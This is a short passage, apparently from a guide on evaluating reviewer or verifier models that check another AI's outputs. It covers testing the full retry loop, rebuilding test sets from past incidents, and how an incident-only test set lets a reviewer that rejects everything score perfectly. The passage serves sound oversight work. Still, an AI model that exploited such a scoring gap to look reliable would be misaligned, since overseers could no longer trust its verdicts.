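If the system will retry or revise rejected answers instead of sending them to a person, the builder should run the full loop with the best few generator-verifier pairs and score the final answers, because single-round rates don't measure how often a retry fixes an answer or makes it worse. Bui and Mai's comparison of ways to choose a reviewer also supports scoring the final answers.

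The trial needs repeating whenever one of the models changes. According to paddo, Anthropic turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewer, and keeps new prompts, tools or models for the reviewer only if the score rises. Test cases drawn only from incidents are all bad changes, so a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The builder should add at least as many correct changes and track how often the reviewer rejects each kind.
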